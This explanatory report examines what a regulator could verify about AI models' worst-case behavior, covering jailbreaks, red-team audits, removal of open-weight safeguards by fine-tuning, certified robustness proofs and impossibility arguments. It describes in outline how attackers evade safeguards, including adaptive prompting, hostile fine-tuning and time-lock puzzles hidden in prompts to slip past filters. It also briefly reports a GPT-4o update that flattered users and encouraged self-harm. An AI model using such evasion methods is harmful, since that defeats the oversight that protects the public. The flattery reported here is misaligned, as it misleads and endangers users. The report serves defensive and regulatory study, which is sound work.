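# What a regulator could verify about a model's worst-case behavior

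## What worst-case behavior is and which claims about it can be checked

The worst-case behavior of an AI model is the most harmful output or action that any input within a stated scope can produce. Anyone can measure average behavior by sending the model a few thousand typical requests and grading the answers, but the worst case may depend on one unusual request that nobody has thought to send. Regulators have reason to care about the worst case because a model can score very well on average, giving good advice to a million people, and still give one person a working plan for shutting down a hospital network.

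Developers, government institutes and independent researchers look for worst-case behavior mainly by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model fail. They keep finding new failures, so a regulator has to work out what anyone could truthfully certify about a model when somebody will probably find another failure soon.

### From a model to a deployed system

A language model is a file of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict text in tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word. A model trained on enough text learns many dangerous things along with useful ones. In some fields the two are hard to separate. For example, someone who can find a flaw in a program can either repair it or exploit it.

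The public uses this file together with its safeguards, which are the measures meant to stop the deployed model from helping with harm. Refusal training adjusts the weights so that the model declines dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, screen requests and outputs and block those they score as harmful. The developer's staff monitor past use for patterns of misuse, and access controls limit who may use the model and how. Each safeguard sometimes fails, so developers combine several. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this defence-in-depth.

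*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from the US developer Anthropic, describes one such stack. Anthropic set the classifiers on its Fable 5 model to block plainly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and also ambiguous ones, such as searching for security vulnerabilities. It also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably innocent, because a classifier that errs toward blocking will miss fewer real attacks. As a result, users have some reasonable requests refused.

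A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaks vary greatly in what they unlock. Some yield only harmless help that the safeguards block as a safety margin. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behavior. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each task. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at the end of June 2026, but it wrote that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible". Test results support that view, since the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

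### Why failed attacks prove so little

A single transcript of a system helping with a serious cyberattack refutes the claim that no input can make it do so. Testers cannot establish the claim even with a thousand hours of failed attempts, because it covers every input and they have tried only some of them.

Could testers try everything? Suppose, as a round number, that the model's vocabulary has 100,000 distinct tokens. The number of possible prompts of just 50 tokens, a couple of sentences, is then

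100,000⁵⁰ = (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰.

A trillion computers, each testing a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang (about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds), would by now have tested roughly 4 × 10⁴¹ of the 10²⁵⁰ possible fifty-token prompts. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but gibberish sometimes works as an attack, and excluding it would still leave too many prompts to test. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each position, 10⁵⁰ prompts would remain, and the same computers would need about three billion billion years to test them. Fifty tokens is also very short by current standards. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives a limit of one million tokens for that model, which the Chinese developer released in October 2026. And since models usually choose their tokens partly at random, one harmless answer does not show that the same prompt will always get a harmless answer.

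Random sampling does not support the claim either, because attackers do not choose prompts at random. A static attack, which is fixed in advance, may well fail. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack based on how the model and its safeguards respond. By building on attempts that nearly worked, the attacker can find within an afternoon a prompt that random sampling would almost never produce.

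### Five claims a regulator might ask for

A regulator has to accept a weaker claim about worst-case behavior to get one that evidence can settle. The five claims below all concern the same harm and run from strongest to weakest.

1. The all-inputs claim: no input can make the system help with a serious cyberattack.
2. The defined-set claim: no input in a set that the regulator wrote down beforehand can do so.
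3. The budget claim: no attacker with, say, 200 hours, $50,000 and an ordinary customer account can do so.
4. The rate claim: in ordinary use, the system gives such help in fewer than one conversation in ten million.
5. The procedure claim: a named team carried out a stated test on stated dates and recorded the results.

Only two kinds of evidence could settle the all-inputs claim. One is a mathematical proof that covers every input. Such proofs exist for some narrow properties of some models, but a proof needs an exact definition of what it excludes. "Help with a serious cyberattack" has no such definition, since the same list of software flaws helps both an intruder and a maintainer. The other is a demonstration that the model lacks the ability to help, rather than being trained to refuse, since no prompt will get a working exploit out of a model too weak to write one. This evidence is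 more promising, but the demonstration is itself a set of tests, and someone may later get more out of the model than the testers did.

If a defined set of inputs is small, testing every one can be enough to check a claim about it. Suppose up to two words of a 50-word request can change, each to one of 20 listed substitutes. That makes 1 + 50 × 20 + 1,225 × 400 = 491,001 variants, and a laboratory can run all of them with the randomness in the model's answers switched off. With up to four changes there are about 37 billion variants, and a proof may take less work than testing. But attackers can also use inputs outside the set. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), from FAR.AI, an AI safety organization in Berkeley, reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with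 up to 99.4% of requests under one simple attack. A certificate that the model refuses direct requests would have been almost accurate but would have offered little protection.

One successful attack within the budget refutes the budget claim. Strong attackers who spend the whole budget and fail support the claim but can't prove it, because a more skilled team might have succeeded in the same 200 hours, and next year's tools will let attackers do more in that time. The size of the budget also matters greatly. In tests described in the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If attempts were independent, that would mean a success rate of about 7% for one attempt and 97% for fifty. Real attackers learn as they go, so the true figures will differ, but an attack success rate is hard to interpret without the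 number of attempts.

A regulator can check a claim about a failure rate with ordinary statistics. The regulator, or someone it trusts, draws a large random sample of real conversations, grades them, and computes an upper limit on the failure rate at a stated level of confidence. This limit is useful for judging the risk of accidents but much less useful for judging the risk of attacks, because attackers choose their inputs. The overall rate can be tiny even if everyone who has the right prompt gets help every time. Even without attackers, a low rate can mean daily failures in a large service. If one conversation in ten million fails, a service that handles a hundred million conversations a day has ten failures a day.

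The procedure claim is the easiest to verify, since a regulator can settle it completely with logs, transcripts and an observer in the room. Alone, it places no limit on what the model will do, because even a test too weak to find anything would satisfy it. But the stronger empirical claims depend on it, because a statement that attackers failed within 200 hours is only as good as the evidence that they spent 200 hours trying.

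### What the claim has to name

No one can check the claim "Fable 5 does not help with serious cyberattacks" as written, because it doesn't specify which safeguards are running, which version it covers, what kind of access the attacker has, or what counts as help.

The safeguards come first because the same weights can be used in two very different products. Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same model. It released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. A red team that failed against Fable 5 would learn little about what Mythos 5 will do.

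Versions matter because developers change safeguards without changing the product's name. A reported bypass led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic then trained an additional classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Test results from the launch version therefore describe a system that Anthropic no longer runs. The new classifier also blocks more innocent coding requests, so earlier measurements of the system's usefulness are out of date too.

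The form of access can matter more than either. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, while the weights stay on the company's servers. *Illusory Safety* (FAR.AI, February 2025) reported that fine-tuning easily removed the guardrails of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, none of which had published weights. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) records that OpenAI offered fine-tuning for several of its GPT-4.1 models, while Anthropic offered it only for the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku, with safety mitigations. A certificate based on testing a model through its chat interface would not cover versions that customers have fine-tuned.

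Access also includes what the model can reach. A model connected to tools that run code may be able to carry out an intrusion that a text-only model could only describe. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh of the AI platform Hugging Face: "Safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model." Ghosh is referring to the permissions that an AI agent receives and the isolated computing environments in which it runs, and a claim about worst-case behavior should specify both.

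A claim about worst-case behavior needs to specify the harm because developers do not defend every subject equally. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, put the time to break safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A statement that a system "resists jailbreaks" leaves out that thirtyfold difference. The claim also needs a threshold for the harm. For example, a claim that a model won't help with a serious cyberattack may be true if only writing a working exploit counts as help, but false if finding a vulnerability also counts. Compliance alone is a poor threshold because, as AISI points out, a compliant answer may be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

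A checkable version would be something like this: "The system that a named company served on July 1, with the classifiers active on that date, does not produce a working chain of exploits for an attacker who has 200 hours and a standard account without fine-tuning or code execution." Each part of that sentence rules out a way for the claim to be true but misleading.

### When the weights are public

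Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download and run. This changes what there is to certify, because the download doesn't include most of the safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can easily switch off any filter outside the model, and that nobody can monitor use centrally or recall the copies. When outside evaluators found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

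Refusal training is retained in the released weights, but users can train it away. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defense can at best make removing them laborious. The all-inputs claim about refusals therefore no longer holds once the weights are released, which leaves only a budget claim that allows the attacker to alter the model as well as prompt it.

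Published defenses are often reported to withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues find that when other teams attack these defenses, the best hold for only several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker minutes and cost tens of dollars.

The broadest test so far, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, five of which carried published defenses, and tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. It scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1 and counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, since a model that complies but has lost its abilities is not much of a threat. For every model, at least one attack pushed the harmfulness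 score above 0.74. The models had at most 8 billion weights, so the numbers do not carry over directly to the largest models, though it is hard to see why size alone would make refusals harder to remove.

Attackers may not need to retrain a model to make it behave harmfully. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) argue that the harmful knowledge is already in the model and that a jailbreak can reach it, whereas many defenses assume that harmful behavior has to come from new training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that people who run a model on their own machines can manipulate its prompts or internal states with far fewer resources than retraining requires. A regulator who tested only for resistance to fine-tuning would miss these easier attacks.

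If a model's refusals do not last, the remaining protection is its inability to do harmful tasks, so the claim worth checking is about what it can do with every safeguard removed. Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous skills by filtering dangerous material out of its training data. Casper and colleagues report that filtering markedly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks in some studies but failed in another. In October 2026, AISI assessed filtering on open-weight models of proteins and found it effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Filtering is harder to use against cyberattacks because offensive and defensive skills overlap so much that removing one may damage the other. A model can also look up knowledge it lacks if its user connects it to a search tool.

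Two Chinese developers have nonetheless moved in this direction. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro itself before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The 99.4% compliance rate that Struppek and colleagues measured does not show whether this worked, because a model can comply with a request and still do the task badly. In December 2026, DeepSeek adopted a policy of assessing its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately, and of testing the weights without the service's safeguards, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). If a model matches the global frontier in a risk area such as cyberattacks, DeepSeek may release its weights only with documented evidence that the model is far enough below the company's own red lines.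 Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that such self-imposed commitments will always survive commercial pressure, which is a fair reason for an outsider to check them.

An outside evaluator has to test a model quickly if the results are to come out before its weights do. Moonshot put an earlier model, Kimi K3, online on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before that deadline. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped with exploit development and offensive operations without pushback, but was well behind the leading US models in skill. The protection therefore came from its limited skill rather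 than from refusals.

A regulator can test an open-weight model for as long as it likes, without asking permission. As AISI notes, the provider cannot change the model after release, so the regulator can test the exact file that everyone else has. But if it finds a problem, it cannot get that problem fixed in copies already downloaded.

### Four sources of evidence

Regulators can use four tools. In a pass/fail audit, red-teamers attack a named system under agreed rules and report whether they broke it. Measures of attack effort quantify the time, money or skill that a break required. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws. Incident reporting collects failures that are discovered after release, while the public is using the system.

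## What can be proved instead of tested

Audits, measures of attack effort, bounties and incident reports all depend on somebody finding a failure, but a mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers have such proofs, called robustness certificates, for some machine-learning systems. These are theorems, not the official certificates that a regulator would issue. Each one guarantees that the system's answer to one particular input will stay the same if the input is changed in any of a stated set of ways.

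### How randomized smoothing works

The best-known method began with pictures. By adjusting the pixels of a photograph very slightly, an attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel it, although the photograph looks the same to a person. Exact proofs that this cannot happen work only for small networks. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem because it needs no knowledge of what goes on inside the network. Others had proposed the technique, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest guarantee that it can give. It works as follows:

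1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and take the most common label as the answer.
3. From the vote, compute a lower limit p on the share of all possible noisy copies that would get this label.
4. If p is above one half, no alteration smaller than R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can change the answer.

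The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a normal distribution lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The general formula is R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is a lower limit on the winning label's share and p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's. When p_B = 1 − p_A, it simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

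Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies "dog". With 99.9% confidence, p is then at least 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. An alteration of size 1 could turn one black pixel white, or change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

The proof works because an attacker who alters the picture by a distance d also moves the cloud of noisy copies by d, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, all the copies with a different label lie in the direction of the attack. Even then, the share of copies labeled "dog" is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a share. For d = 1, this minimum is Φ(0.33), or about 63%, so "dog" is still the majority label. At d = 1.16, the minimum drops to 50% and the guarantee ends.

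This guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original classifier, and the label "dog" could still be wrong. The noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier that Cohen and colleagues used for a radius of 1 labeled 57% of unaltered pictures correctly. For 37% of pictures, its label was both correct and provably stable up to that radius. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds.

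### Why the method transfers poorly to language

Tokens can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. As Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, normally distributed noise has no clear meaning for tokens, so defenses for text hide or replace tokens at random instead. For these defenses, the size of an attack is the number of tokens it changes.

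The number of changed tokens is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence, while a paraphrase can change every token and leave the request the same. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a harmful request followed by an instruction to refuse it and explain the danger. A detector would be right to change its verdict, even though the added instruction is short.

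Attackers also have no reason to make only small changes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that limiting the size of a change made sense for images, because replacing a cat with a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack. A harmful answer from a language model is a failure whatever the prompt was. The attacker can write an entirely new prompt, invent a role for the model to play, or spread the request over a long conversation.

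Proofs about harmful answers are also limited because harm has no exact definition. Researchers usually have another language model judge whether an answer is harmful, so a proof would at best cover that model's verdicts. Rando and colleagues note that these judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and that attackers can fool them. Human practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also had trouble classifying answers that mixed harmful and harmless passages, and judging whether a jailbreak would cause real-world harm.

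### What certified defenses for text do guarantee

Some proofs about text exist. They mostly concern filters (classifiers that label prompts harmful or safe) and cover specific kinds of edits to the prompt.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a defense against attackers who add tokens to a harmful request. Suppose a safety filter would catch the plain request, and the attacker appends up to 20 tokens of gibberish to fool it. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions must be the plain request, so the filter will catch it. The argument holds for every possible string of up to 20 tokens.

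The filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests is a lower limit on its accuracy under attack, which reduces a hard question about attacks to an easy one about plain requests. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, that limit was 92%, measured on 520 harmful requests. A small classifier trained for the job caught all 120 harmful requests in its test set. Both versions let through at least 97% of safe prompts.

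The number of checks grows as the attacker gets more freedom. If the attacker can insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the filter must run about 2,000 checks. If the added tokens can be scattered, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to erase 20 tokens. Kumar and colleagues needed 28 seconds per prompt to allow for just six scattered tokens. Erase-and-check covers only additions. If the attacker rewords the request, erasing tokens won't recover the version that the filter detects.

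Smoothing can cover substitutions, but only a few. A smoothed detector could take a majority vote over copies of a prompt in which each token has a 90% chance of being hidden. If an attacker changes d tokens, the chance that a copy hides all of them is 0.9^d, and the detector's answer on such a copy stays the same. The share of copies that it flags can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.9^d. If it flagged 95% before the attack, it will flag at least 54% after five changes, but after six the guaranteed minimum is 48%, which is no longer a majority. Few detectors could recognize a harmful request from a tenth of its tokens, and hiding fewer tokens weakens the guarantee. If each token had a 50% chance of being hidden, a single change could overturn the same 95% vote.

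Chen and colleagues replaced tokens at random instead of hiding them. They certified a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of about two changed tokens. They certified a different detector against an average of 6.4 changed tokens when the attacker could change only a region at the end of the prompt.

Chen and colleagues also found that failed attacks are especially weak evidence for randomized defenses. Their strongest attack, which had full access to the model, succeeded close to 100% of the time against nearly all the non-random defenses they tested, but failed 62% to 88% of the time against randomized ones. They still expected the true robustness of the randomized defenses to be quite low, because the attack could add enough text to change a prompt's meaning. Their explanation is that randomness makes the prompts that would work harder to find without removing them.

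A regulator should also have somebody independent check the proofs. Cheng and colleagues trained a model to cope with hidden tokens and report that the success rate of one class of automated attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. But their formula for the certified radius, the number of token changes the guarantee covers, appears to be wrong. Suppose each copy of a 100-token prompt hides half the tokens and an attacker changes five. Only about 3% of copies hide all five, so the model could change its answer on the other 97%. Yet the formula certifies the prompt against those five changes if the copies' answers were nearly unanimous before the attack. The drop in attack success may be real, but it was measured in tests and doesn't guarantee how the model will behave in the worst case.

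Other certificates depend on assumptions about the attack. The proof for SmoothLLM, which scrambles characters at random and takes a majority vote, assumes that an attack always fails once some number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because success rates decline gradually. It replaces the assumption with success rates measured on known attacks. This is more realistic, but the guarantee then covers only attacks that behave like the known ones.

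Long conversations weaken guarantees further. If every turn is safe with a probability of at least 95%, the guarantee for ten turns is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and for twenty it is 36%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by assuming that conversations mostly stay within a few clusters of similar states. In one of the paper's examples, the guarantee for twenty turns rises from 12% to 24%. This guarantee covers only small edits, such as a few changed characters per message, and not attacks that gradually steer a conversation toward a harmful subject.

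### A proposed certificate for failure rates

A regulator might therefore accept a statistical limit on failures instead of proof. Levy and Perl proposed in *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026) that AI systems in high-risk uses should have such a limit certified before deployment.

In the first stage, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability, δ. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which engineers cannot work out for a society because it reflects how many accidents that society will tolerate. Regulators and developers together define ε, the range of input variations that the certificate covers. In the second stage, the developer checks the system against δ and ε with two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA.

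RoMA repeatedly varies one input at random within ε and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution, after rescaling if necessary, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would cross a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs of one category, averages the results and adds a margin of error. The network passes if the resulting upper limit is at most δ.

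The separation of the two stages is the best part of the proposal. It makes somebody accountable to the public choose the number, and an outsider can repeat the test without access to the weights. The statistics are less convincing. Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an automatic braking system and borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They did not measure a real braking system. Their margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and for a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence it requires

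ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples.

At a million images a second, that would take more than 70,000 years. The units don't match either, since aviation measures failures per hour and the tools measure them per image.

RoMA has been accurate in small tests, but not nearly accurate enough to measure a failure rate of one in a billion. In a test of a language model with random typing errors, it estimated robustness at 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. The error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the failure rate in the braking example.

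For worst-case behavior, the certificate's exclusions matter more. Levy and Perl exclude all malicious attacks and any inputs outside ε. They also report that when the variations are typing errors, language models' scores often fail the test for a normal distribution, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. One of their remedies is to redefine ε until the scores pass, but then the choice of which risks to certify would depend partly on what passes the test. The certificate could suit a braking camera that has to cope with glare, if regulators chose a less demanding δ, but it would reveal little about how a chatbot behaves under attack.

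### Is a perfect filter impossible?

Some researchers argue that no future defense will close these gaps. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that have less computing time than the model they guard. Most real filters are like this, because checking every prompt with a second model as large as the first would be expensive.

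Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but slow to solve. The setter multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, chooses a number r, and asks for the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but as far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to start with r and square t times in sequence, so extra computers do not help. An attacker can encrypt a harmful request so that the solution unlocks it, then hide the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A model with enough time solves the puzzle and obeys the request, but a filter without that time cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

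The theorem proves that such a model could exist, but not that any company's model is one. The model in the proof looks for hidden puzzles because Ball and colleagues designed it to, whereas an ordinary model would answer only the innocent text. An attacker could ask an agent to decode the message, but that instruction would be visible to the filter. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones, as in 2016, when a thief used a flaw once thought purely theoretical to take more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

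A filter on the model's answers could still catch harmful text after the model has decoded the request. Ball and colleagues prove that output filters can fail too, but only where harm is hard to recognize from the answer. Where it is easy to recognize, they write, output filters are trivial to build. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that input and output classifiers have performed strongly in tests. The theorem does count against officially certifying a filter as safe to use with any model, including one from an untrusted developer.

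In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues more broadly that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past it. He adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. In June 2026 NIST presented the argument as a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

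The proof concerns statements of the form "no program of n bits or fewer prints the prompt x". There are only finitely many such programs, so this is true of infinitely many prompts. Suppose a reliable checker could verify one such statement for a very large n. A search program could then run through all prompts and all proofs until the checker approved one, and print that prompt. The search program needs only some fixed code and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down, so it is much shorter than n bits. But it would print a prompt that no program of n bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never verify such a statement when n is that large.

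That reasoning is sound, but it concerns the length of programs, not harm, so it does not prove Vassilev's conclusion that harmful prompts will evade any policy. A filter that blocks every prompt cannot verify those statements either, yet no jailbreak gets past it. The same is true of a service that accepts only 1,000 approved questions. The same objection applies to Vassilev's version for models with finite limits on prompt length.

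The conclusion may still hold for general-purpose chatbots, but the evidence for it is experimental. For example, AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. Vassilev recommends continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds, which is good advice with or without the theorem.

Related arguments rely on limits to what computers can decide. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way. According to *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), any finite set of rules will leave some safe programs uncertified. But a regulator doesn't have to judge every possible program, because it can refuse a certificate whenever it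 has no proof and leave developers to build systems that are easier to verify. Some safe products would then go uncertified, which would harm their developers but not endanger the public.

### What a regulator can have proved today

The most useful proofs available now concern the ordinary software around a model. Suppose an AI agent can act only through a gateway program that allows it to read one folder and send ten emails a day. Engineers can prove from the gateway's code that it will never send an eleventh email in a day, whatever the model writes. The proof treats the model as a source of arbitrary text, so it also holds for jailbreaks that nobody has discovered. A regulator can therefore verify a claim about all inputs, though only for this narrow harm. The impossibility arguments do not apply because the gateway only has to count emails, not recognize harmful ones.

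Engineers can prove other hard limits in the same way, such as that no payment goes out without a person's signed approval, or that code written by the model runs only on a machine without a network connection. Aviation regulators already have experience with this kind of evidence. Levy and Perl describe how certification of flight software relies on code review, analysis of the paths a program can take, and formal proofs that the program meets its specification.

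Proofs about neural networks themselves are possible when the network is small and the requirement is exact. Researchers have verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 300 neurons, but exact counts of their failures took hours, and on slightly larger networks the computation had not finished after 24 hours. For a chatbot's input filter, a regulator could require a guarantee like that of erase-and-check, which ensures that if the filter flags a request, it will still flag it after any 20 tokens are added to the end. This would stop an easy class of automated attack, but not an attacker who rewords the request.

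Each of these proofs has conditions. A proof about the gateway assumes that the operating system and hardware work properly and that the agent has no way around the gateway. Even then, the gateway doesn't prevent harm within its limits, since one of the ten permitted emails could be a convincing fraud. If the weights are public, users can run the model without the gateway. A limit on actions also doesn't help when the answer itself is harmful, as when a chatbot gives its user a working exploit.

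## Running a pass/fail red-team audit

Nobody can currently prove whether a chatbot will give someone a working exploit, so a regulator who wants to know has to let people try to get one. The regulator sets the rules of a pass/fail audit in advance, and a reasonable-looking choice at almost any step can turn a fail into a pass.

### Fixing the scope

The audit plan takes the system, version and safeguards from the claim, and then lists the harms to test for. US government testers concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a newsletter article from May 2026. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal led by the auditing institute AVERI, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want a much broader list: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. They also want auditors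 to examine the whole company, since a model can do harm before anyone outside has access to it.

For a claim about worst-case behavior, a short list of subjects is better. If testers have 200 hours and ten subjects, each subject gets 20 hours, which may not be enough to break the best-defended ones. The drawback is that developers will work hardest on the subjects they expect the audit to cover. A regulator can limit this by announcing the subjects but keeping the actual requests secret. Similarly, MLCommons, an industry consortium, gives developers practice prompts for its safety benchmark but withholds a separate official set. Its draft jailbreak benchmark, which Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) describe in *AILuminate Security*, took its prompts from the practice set, which is fine for trying out a method but not for an official audit.

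For each harm, the plan should also describe an answer that would count as a failure. Otherwise the company and the testers will argue about the threshold after they have seen the transcripts.

### Access to the model

Testers need at least an ordinary customer's access, which lets them send prompts and read answers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes two deeper levels of access. At the first, testers also see the probability the model gave to each possible next token, which can show that a refused prompt came close to working. At the second, they have the model's weights, so they can observe its internal states and calculate how changing the prompt would affect the answer.

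Most attackers can only send prompts to a hosted model, and that is often enough. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, found that most published attacks need only prompts. The argument for giving auditors deeper access is that it could help them make up for having only a few weeks, while attackers have as long as the product is on sale. But internal access helps less than one might expect. Nasr and colleagues still found attacks that calculate changes from a model's internals unreliable against language models, and they generally recommend methods that work directly on the text.

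An unguarded version of the model, without refusal training or classifiers, is probably more useful to test than a guarded one. Testing it shows whether the model is unable to do harm or is only prevented by its safeguards. Testers can also switch safeguards on one at a time to see which ones hold. If testers fail to get past three safeguards together, they can't tell whether all three held or only one did.

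The verdict should come from attacks on the product that customers use. The developer has to decide whether its staff may suspend the testers' accounts during the audit. Suspensions could end the audit within hours, but forbidding them leaves out one of the product's safeguards. A sensible compromise is to let the testers continue but record when the developer would have stopped them. The regulator could also buy a few ordinary accounts without telling the developer, to check that customers get the same system as the testers.

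### Who can obtain a test

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. It presumes such risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's original timetable the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin a year later. The Commission can then demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

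Developers can show that they comply with European law by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter asks them to have qualified outside evaluators test a model, in addition to their own tests, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. But each developer decides what level of risk it will accept, so there is no common pass mark.

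The United States relies on voluntary agreements. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory license or approval. Its benchmarks measure what a model can do but don't establish whether the safeguards on the released product work.

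Outsiders know little about how this works in practice. The White House finished the voluntary framework for these tests by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents, as Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It had still not published them on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

CAISI's own agreements are also voluntary. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to supply models with limited or no guardrails, and Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The June order doesn't mention CAISI. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer questions about this, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

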